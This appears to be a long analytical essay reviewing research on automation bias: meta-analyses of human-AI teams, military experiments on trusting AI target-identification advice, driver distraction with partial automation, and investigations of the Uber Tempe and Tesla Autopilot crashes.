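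### Is the combination better than its better half?

Ideally, a person working with a machine does better than either would alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked whether this happens. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and both together.

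People with AI usually did better than people alone. But on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in tasks where people had to decide something, such as whether an image was fake. Tasks where they had to create something showed a small average gain that was not statistically significant.

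The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did the task better. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on classifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

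In the hotel experiment, people must have overruled more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones, since they did worse with the AI's help than the AI did alone. The AI gets 73 out of 100 reviews right. The published totals do not include how many right and wrong answers people overruled, but if they corrected 10 of the 27 wrong answers and overruled 14 of the right ones, they would get 69 right. Their 31 errors would be the 17 wrong answers they accepted and the 14 right answers they rejected.

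These results give some support to the strong version of the argument, that better machines make people's decisions worse. They suggest that a user can go from improving the results to worsening them when the machine becomes better than she is at the task. But Vaccaro and her colleagues compared different experiments rather than following the same people as their machine improved. A person and machine together can also keep improving while falling behind the machine alone. Most of these scores count every mistake equally. An officer would lose the same one point for vetoing a lawful strike as for approving a strike on a family, so experiments on target identification have to measure the two errors separately.

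Much of this evidence is about AI systems that newer ones have overtaken. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of general-purpose AI with contributions from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The exact error rates in these experiments will probably become outdated first. The tendency to follow wrong advice seems more durable, since it appeared in students using simple software in the 1990s and in pathologists using a neural network in 2026.

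### The same people, both errors

As a group, the pathologists were both too trusting and too sceptical. They accepted wrong advice that overturned correct judgements, yet Rosbach and colleagues also found them reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not it was right. They gave less weight to poor advice than to good advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but they never disregarded the poor advice altogether. Because they didn't divide neatly into the too trusting and the too sceptical, an employer couldn't simply train or select them on that basis.

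The pilots were inconsistent, because they shut down an engine on evidence that they themselves called insufficient. This supports Premise 3 more directly than if people always trusted a machine too much by the same amount, because designers could plan for a constant error.

Inconsistency is also harder to correct. In the hotel example, people accepted 59 of the AI's right answers and 17 of its wrong ones. Suppose a stern warning made them reject a tenth of those answers at random. They would avoid about two errors but make about six new ones, and their score would fall from 69 to about 65. Telling them to trust the AI more would raise their score, but accepting every answer would only bring it to 73, the AI's own score. To score higher than the AI alone, they would have to get better at recognising its wrong answers.

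## Experiments and surveys on decisions to use force

Most experiments on machine advice ask people to read gauges, make forecasts or judge images. A few ask people to decide what to attack, and some of these have recruited cadets or serving military personnel. Nobody was in danger, so these experiments cannot reproduce the pressure of combat, but they can show whether people treat a machine's advice differently when the decision is about killing, and whether military people handle it better than civilians.

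### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The largest experiment used a task that junior military staff might do. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether an aeroplane in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. Participants had a guide to the features that distinguish the two, such as wing and tail shape. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned each time whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which parts of the aeroplane were hidden.

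After each of these ten answers, a supposed team member usually offered a second opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through them, and whether the advice was right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions. In a ninth, the participant got no advice and no chance to change the answer.

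People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often after advice from a well-tested human analyst than from a well-tested algorithm, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often after advice from the algorithm. They also switched three or four percentage points more often when the picture was harder.

The best-known finding is that people who knew a moderate amount about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background from their experience with programming and AI applications, how much they had heard about AI, and two quiz questions. The predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with middling scores, and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what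 they know. They interpret the pattern as showing that people who know nothing about AI are averse to it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about the right amount.

The switching rates alone can't support that interpretation, because they combine changes from right to wrong with changes from wrong to right. People with the most background switched less (16%) than those with the least (20%). If the higher rate is a sign of aversion, treating the lower one as a sign of balance requires further evidence.

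Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly during practice, and at which of their answers changed for better or worse after AI advice. About half of those changes were improvements for people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for people with a lot. This suggests that people with more background were better at telling good advice from bad, which matters more than how often they switched. But few people were near the top of the scale for AI background, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly.

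It's also hard to say how much participants should have relied on the advice. It was right only about half the time, no matter how well tested the adviser was said to be, and participants had no way to discover this. They did little better themselves, averaging 53% in practice on a task where guessing gives 50%.

### The same task at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. They tested for automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder rounds a hidden feature could make it impossible to check the advice against the picture.

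The cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Both figures understate how often wrong advice changed people's answers, because they also count rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

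Even they are probably too low for that purpose. Someone whose first answer was wrong already agrees with wrong advice, so she has nothing to change. Only people who started with the right answer could be talked out of it. Kahn and colleagues do not report how many there were, but practice scores allow a rough estimate:

| Rounds counted | Cadets who switched to the wrong answer | Civilians who switched to the wrong answer |
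|---|---|---|
| All easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Rounds with wrong advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds with wrong advice and a right first answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 28–35% |

The last row is based on the assumptions that the advice was wrong in half of the rounds and that cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, which was their practice score. For civilians, the assumed share of right first answers ranges from 52%, their practice score, to 65%. The range includes higher figures because at 52%, wrong advice would have changed civilians' minds more often than right advice did, which seems unlikely.

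Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when it had finished its testing and 4.6% when it had not, while civilians switched at almost the same rate either way. This suggests the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's text gives overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, but its tables give 14% and 23%.

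### Did people reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also reported algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians'. They concluded that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept correct advice. This conclusion is doubtful because of how they seem to have counted these rounds.

They defined following advice as switching to match it. Suppose a cadet answers "enemy", the AI also identifies an enemy, and the cadet keeps her answer. She has accepted the advice, but she hasn't switched, so a simple count would record her as rejecting it.

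The published totals suggest that Kahn and colleagues included rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed from the start. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, or 1,180 in total, and they got AI advice in about 44% of all rounds. That comes to about 519 easy rounds with advice, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues analysed. The advice was right in roughly 258 of them, and the paper counts 229 as aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of the rounds with correct advice, but they were wrong only 23% of the time.

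The result changes when we exclude the rounds in which the first answer probably already matched the advice. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, correct advice contradicted them in about 59 rounds, and they rejected it in about 30, or half. By the same calculation, civilians rejected between 72% and 80% of the correct advice that contradicted them. These figures are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and the real rounds did. But they suggest that cadets may have been better than civilians at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice. Anyone with the raw data could check this by counting only the rounds in which the first answer and the advice differed.

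Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not test errors of omission. Participants could not revise their answers when the adviser was silent. An officer using a real targeting system also has to notice an ambulance that the software failed to mark, and these results do not show how often a cadet would do so.

### Simulated killing on random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on simulated drone strikes, the first with 135 students in a laboratory and the second with 423 Americans online. Participants could check the advice only against their memories, whereas people in the easier aircraft rounds could check it against the picture. Alan Wagner, who had worked on the experiment with the robot in the smoke, was part of the research team.

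In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and then she either fired a missile or withdrew. Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike, and explained that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so refusing to fire at anyone was not a safe choice.

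The robot introduced itself as fallible. In fact its opinions were random, and it contradicted the participant in half of the rounds.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First identifications that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
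| Final identifications that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed with them, people kept their answer about 98% of the time. Accuracy over all 12 rounds therefore fell by about 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group, roughly half the drop that the table shows for rounds when the robot disagreed.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of it on a screen. Online, people changed their identification after 68% or 69% of disagreements with a talking robot, and after 65% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed its answer as text.

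Deferring to the robot was less foolish than it looks from the results. People who changed their answers had rated their confidence in their first answer at around 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If those ratings had been accurate, changing their answers would have been sensible. Their mistake was to assume the robot was competent when they had been given no evidence of it.

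Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have realised the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often, but they had little chance of doing so in 12 rounds. Suppose a good robot is right 90% of the time, a person is right 72% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree in about eight of the 12 rounds, compared with six for the random robot. But the good robot would also agree in six or fewer rounds about 16% of the time, so a participant could not have been at all sure which kind she had.

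The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident stranger. Participants were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the robot could talk them out of a strike more easily than into one. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task is nothing like real military procedure and recommend that future experiments include people with relevant expertise.

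### Military personnel who discounted the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result from an experiment with a more realistic system. Researchers rebuilt the interface of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer and one of the researchers, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information.

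Shereshevsky fairly criticizes legal scholars for assuming automation bias in targeting without testing it. But approving fewer strikes when software recommends them than when officers do is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable as the officers. The study also compares approval rates for the two sources without measuring whether people approve the right targets. In a hypothetical case where half of the proposed targets are lawful, people might approve 80% of the officers' proposals and 70% of the software's. They would trust the software less than the officers but still approve too many of its targets. Shereshevsky describes his work as a single study with clear limitations.

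Caution about each target may not limit the total harm. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 90% of the human process's targets but only half of the AI system's, approved strikes would still rise from 90 a year to over 9,000.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that Australian cadets ignored object-recognition labels when deciding whether to fire. The researchers showed 81 cadets short films in which a stranger carrying either a rifle or a camera approached friendly troops. The cadets played a gunner 500 metres away who could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films had labels like those that object-recognition software puts around people and things, and the researchers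 made some of the labels wrong.

Neither the right labels nor the wrong ones detectably changed the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets were confident enough in what they could see for themselves not to rely on the labels. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. If the result is right, the wrong labels did no harm, but an army that bought the software to prevent mistaken shootings would have wasted its money.

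Being able to check probably explains some of the difference between these cadets and the people in the drone simulation. The cadets could look at the man with the rifle for as long as the film lasted, while the drone operators had to remember a symbol that had vanished. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also switched more when the picture was harder. Being able to check is not always enough. Students in the simulated cockpit followed wrong prompts with the correct gauges in front of them, although they had several jobs to do at once and the cadets had only one.

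### Surveys of trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to study what makes them trust military AI for strategic decisions (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he writes that he varied nine features, including how forces would use a system and who would oversee it.

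Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that officers doubted the merits of working with machines in an imagined war against a rival of similar strength. Their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, how effective they expected it to be, and how it was regulated. Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, examined the common assumption that cadets will readily trust AI in future wars. Kahn and colleagues take this research to mean that cadets are optimistic about AI but discerning about how to use it.

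However, these surveys measured trust, not reliance. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve AI systems they do not trust. The West Point results suggest a similar gap between attitude and behaviour. Cadets were much less likely than civilians to agree that AI is more accurate than people, but participants' general trust in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

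People's own accounts of what influenced them are also unreliable. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But the pilots who remembered warning signs that had never appeared would presumably also have denied following a machine blindly.

### Does training explain the cadets' results?

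Kahn and colleagues see their results as initial evidence that training can help people use military AI safely, but accept that they haven't proved it. West Point teaches every cadet about military technology and has added AI to its courses. But it also selects its students, and the experiment had no untrained cadets for comparison.

The two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. About 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. The cadets also expect to use such systems in combat, which gave them a reason to take the task seriously. The civilians scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce, and some of them may not have been trying.

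Skill at recognising aircraft is a particularly plausible explanation. Someone who can see that the plane is friendly needs no special understanding of AI to reject advice that it is an enemy. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the cadets still did better. But five practice rounds measure skill poorly, since someone who guesses has a 50% chance of getting at least three right, so the adjustment removes only part of the effect of skill.

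The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little since 2022. The first point is convincing for people's initial answers but less so for how they respond to an AI's advice, because by 2025 many more people had seen a chatbot confidently give a wrong answer.

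If AI education were the cause, people with more AI background should have followed wrong advice less often. Kahn and colleagues found no significant effect of background after accounting for who was a cadet. They assumed that any effect would run steadily in one direction, so they could have missed a rise and fall like the one in the earlier survey. Still, their result doesn't support the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. General military training, selection, skill or effort might have protected them. An academy could find out whether such teaching helps by teaching a randomly chosen half of its cadets about automation bias before the test and the other half afterwards.

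Even if training is the reason, the predicted rate implies that cadets would follow 83 of every 1,000 wrong recommendations when they have a clear picture and no other tasks. Training individuals also cannot correct a bad procedure. Kahn and colleagues note that an armed force might instruct its personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who knows the software is often wrong may still have to approve its targets at the pace her superiors set.

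## Observation of drivers and investigation of crashes

Researchers find out how often drivers pick up a phone on an ordinary trip by fitting cars with cameras and letting people drive as usual. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have run several of these *naturalistic driving studies* together, lending each volunteer a car for a month. Cameras film the driver and the dashboard while other equipment logs the car's speed and location. Trained staff then watch the video and record whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, what else she is doing and, in some studies, where she is looking.

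### Attention with the system on

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, studied 29 drivers around Boston who borrowed a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. They measured how much motorway time the drivers spent on tasks that take a hand and the eyes, such as using a phone, adjusting the dashboard controls or eating. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups:

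| Share of time on other tasks | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| After the first update (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

The first two groups seem to have started out cautious, then relaxed as they got used to the system. The third group was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. The researchers had mostly told the first two groups about the system's limits and the third about its benefits, which may have made a difference. But the third group also had newer software and drove at least twice as many hours as either of the others, so the study can't separate these explanations.

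In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan concluded that the technology was associated with more distraction in all three groups. This slightly overstates the data. On the broad measure in the table, only the middle group was significantly more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the last two weeks. Its ten drivers used the system for a total of about 36 minutes in that period, so they were distracted for 24.7% of that time, or about nine minutes, almost all of it spent eating, grooming and doing similar tasks. The evidence is stronger for particular habits. In the same two weeks, the first group handled their phones 6.3% of the time with Pilot Assist and 1.7% without it.

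Automatic steering may affect drivers' behavior more than automatic speed control does. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study that included adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver. People who often used it in a Range Rover Evoque looked at or picked up their phones more than when they drove manually, but they were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel.

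*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove 12,161 miles with Tesla's version, Autopilot. The car displays a prompt when it senses no turning force on the wheel, and adds sounds if the driver doesn't respond. Between the first week and the fourth, initial prompts rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while prompts that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could leave the wheel alone before the sounds started. In the video around the initial prompts, the share of time with no hand on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking away from the road and the display rose by 9. The researchers coded only the seconds around each prompt, so these two increases don't describe Autopilot driving as a whole.

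*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, found that hands-free driving and downward glances increased as soon as drivers switched Autopilot on. Because the increase was immediate, it looks more like a decision to hand over part of the driving than a gradual loss of attention.

Drivers who pay less attention while using partial automation aren't necessarily making a bad decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 hazards arise on a road and an attentive person driving by hand fails to deal with 1% of them, causing 10 crashes. A partial automation system deals with 900 of the hazards itself. If a distracted driver misses 5% of the other 100, there are 5 crashes, half as many as with driving by hand. If she misses 15%, there are 15. Cameras can record the distraction, but only crash data can show which case is closer to the truth.

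### Insurance data and surveys

Police and insurance records show clear benefits from systems that act only in an emergency. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS estimated in 2017 that a collision warning combined with automatic emergency braking roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle ahead. Partial automation has not shown comparable benefits. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined Nissan and BMW models and found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes beyond those the cars' emergency systems already prevented.

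Insurers usually know which cars have a feature but not whether it was on. If owners use partial automation for a fifth of their miles and it prevents 20% of crashes in those miles, their total crashes fall by only 4%. A change that small is easy to miss, whether it is a decrease or an increase. On present evidence, disabling emergency braking probably makes drivers less safe, but it isn't clear that never using partial automation does.

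Many users overestimate what these systems can do. Mueller and two IIHS colleagues surveyed about 600 regular users, and 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. So did 42% of Autopilot users, but only 12% of people with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems require the driver to watch the road. The gap between brands suggests that design and marketing affect what people believe, although different cars also attract different buyers. Mueller and colleagues also cite the survey as showing that users thought it safer to do other things with the system on than while driving by hand.

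The opposite attitude is also common among the public. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* mentions a survey by the motoring organisation AAA in which more than 60% of Americans said they were afraid of self-driving vehicles. Such fear could make people reject a driverless service that is safer than their own driving, but the survey doesn't show how many would.

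### Tempe, 2018

Karlan and Allen open their paper with an Uber crash that is unusually well documented because the car recorded nearly everything. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, away from any crossing. A Volvo running Uber's experimental software was approaching at about 44 mph.

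| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Nothing |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Detected an emergency, but held back the brakes for one second |
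| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions. But it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of crossing the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The sensors first detected her about four seconds before the software placed her even partly in the car's lane.

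Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a crash required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert her during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, the car would only slow gradually. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

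The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system prevented a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In this report's terms, this was disuse by an organisation. Uber had a technical reason to turn off a system that might have saved Herzberg, but it didn't replace all of that system's functions.

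The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

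She had completed at least three weeks of training, which used moving dummies to represent pedestrians crossing the road away from marked crossings, and had travelled this route 73 times with the software driving. Even 73 trips without a failure could have ruled out only a failure rate above about 4% per trip. Her case is a reason not to expect training alone to produce the practical wisdom that Karlan and Allen describe.

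Her employer, Uber, had reason to expect trouble. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. In the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine. The company had no safety manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing on public roads.

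The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment, supervision and precautions against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's lack of oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. But its report concludes that people are very bad at monitoring automation for failures. If so, the decision to rely on one operator seems at least as important as that operator's failure to watch.

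The Tempe crash is strong evidence for Premise 2, that safe use depends on people choosing well when to rely on the machine. But because the car's engineering was unsound, the crash is weak evidence that human judgement will remain the problem once the engineering is sound. In Uber's simulation, the software it was using six months after the crash would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, without the operator's help.

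### Williston and Mountain View

Two other deaths, one before the Tempe crash and one five days after it, involved cars on sale to the public. In Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a lorry turned across the path of a Tesla on Autopilot, and neither the car nor its driver braked. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB cites inattention and overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause.

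In March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane and into a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, at about 71 mph, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Investigators concluded that he had probably been playing a game on his phone. He had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards that barrier before. Huang was relying on the system at a place where he had seen it fail, even though such experience should help owners judge where to take over.

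### The Autopilot investigation and recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving emergency vehicles stopped on the road. It closed the investigation in April 2024. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators looked at 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. They sorted the other 467 into three types:

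- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left a slippery road.
- In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the car left the road.

At least 13 of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's more detailed analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), estimates that the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of 109 frontal crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19. In a group of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, even though they had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention.

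NHTSA put much of the blame on the design. It compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and found that Tesla's was easy to switch on and did a great deal, but had weak checks on the driver. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, while rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed. The investigators thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the system too much. These findings support the reply that bad reliance comes from bad design, though they don't show how many of the crashes a better design would have prevented.

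Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with stronger warnings. On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked. The agency had 20 reports of crashes since the update, and part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy for drivers to reverse. In a letter the following month, investigators wrote that they could find no difference between the warnings before and after the recall, Fortune (2024) reported. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. Twenty crashes in two million cars don't by themselves show that the update failed, because some would happen even with a good remedy. The apparent lack of change in the warnings is a more serious objection.

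### A jury verdict and Full Self-Driving

In 2019 a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and reached for it. His Tesla ran through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, arguing that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The percentages express a judgement about responsibility, and don't measure how many such crashes a better driver or a better system would prevent.

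Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, also steers through city streets and responds to traffic lights. The version sold to owners is partial automation, because the driver must supervise it. In October 2024, after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, NHTSA began investigating how the system performs in fog, dust and sun glare. In 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, usually the last stage before a recall. By March it had linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to the system's performance in poor visibility and was examining six more, according to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Reuters report.

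*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that regulators found Tesla's software could fail to detect poor visibility or warn the driver in time. In some cases the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driver then has to notice the failure without a warning, when she can't see well either.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another inquiry into traffic violations such as running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). An attentive driver can often correct such a mistake, but only if she notices it before the car enters the junction.

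In a more recent crash, a Tesla hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, identifies the system as Full Self-Driving. A simple count of crashes "involving" the system can mislead because it would include this one, although the driver had taken control of the speed. The finding doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal.

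### Tesla's figures and the crashes nobody sees

Tesla argues that its systems make driving much safer. For the second quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.69 million miles with Autopilot on, compared with one per 963,000 miles in Teslas driven without it and one per 702,000 miles for American drivers in general. Taken at face value, these figures imply that Autopilot reduces crashes per mile to less than a ninth of the average American driver's rate.

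Much of that gap comes from counting different things. Tesla learns mainly of crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, according to NHTSA, and airbags go off in only 18% of police-recorded crashes. If Tesla's national figure covers police-recorded crashes of every kind, the average driver has an airbag crash about once every 3.9 million miles, and Autopilot's advantage shrinks from about 9.5 times to 1.7 times. This correction is rough because Tesla also counts crashes that trigger only the seat-belt tensioners, which makes its record look worse in this comparison, but misses some serious crashes because the car has no phone signal or the impact breaks the antenna.

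Differences in the type of road could explain the rest. Tesla intends Autopilot's steering mainly for motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose that Teslas crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every 800,000 miles elsewhere, whether Autopilot is on or off. If owners drive 90% of their Autopilot miles on motorways but only 30% of their other miles, Autopilot will appear to make crashes 2.7 times rarer even though it prevents none. Drivers also choose when to use it. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) followed two Tesla drivers over three years and found that their likelihood of using driver assistance varied with the type of road.

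Federal investigations have nearly the opposite bias. Suppose Autopilot fails to respond to a stopped vehicle 10,000 times in a year and drivers brake in time 9,900 times. Investigators will see only the other 100 cases and find an inattentive driver in almost all of them. They will have no record of the 99% of failures that drivers caught, or of the crashes that Autopilot prevented by braking while the driver was looking at her phone. NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes therefore show that people fail to supervise Autopilot, sometimes fatally, but not how often they fail or whether the same people would have crashed less without it.

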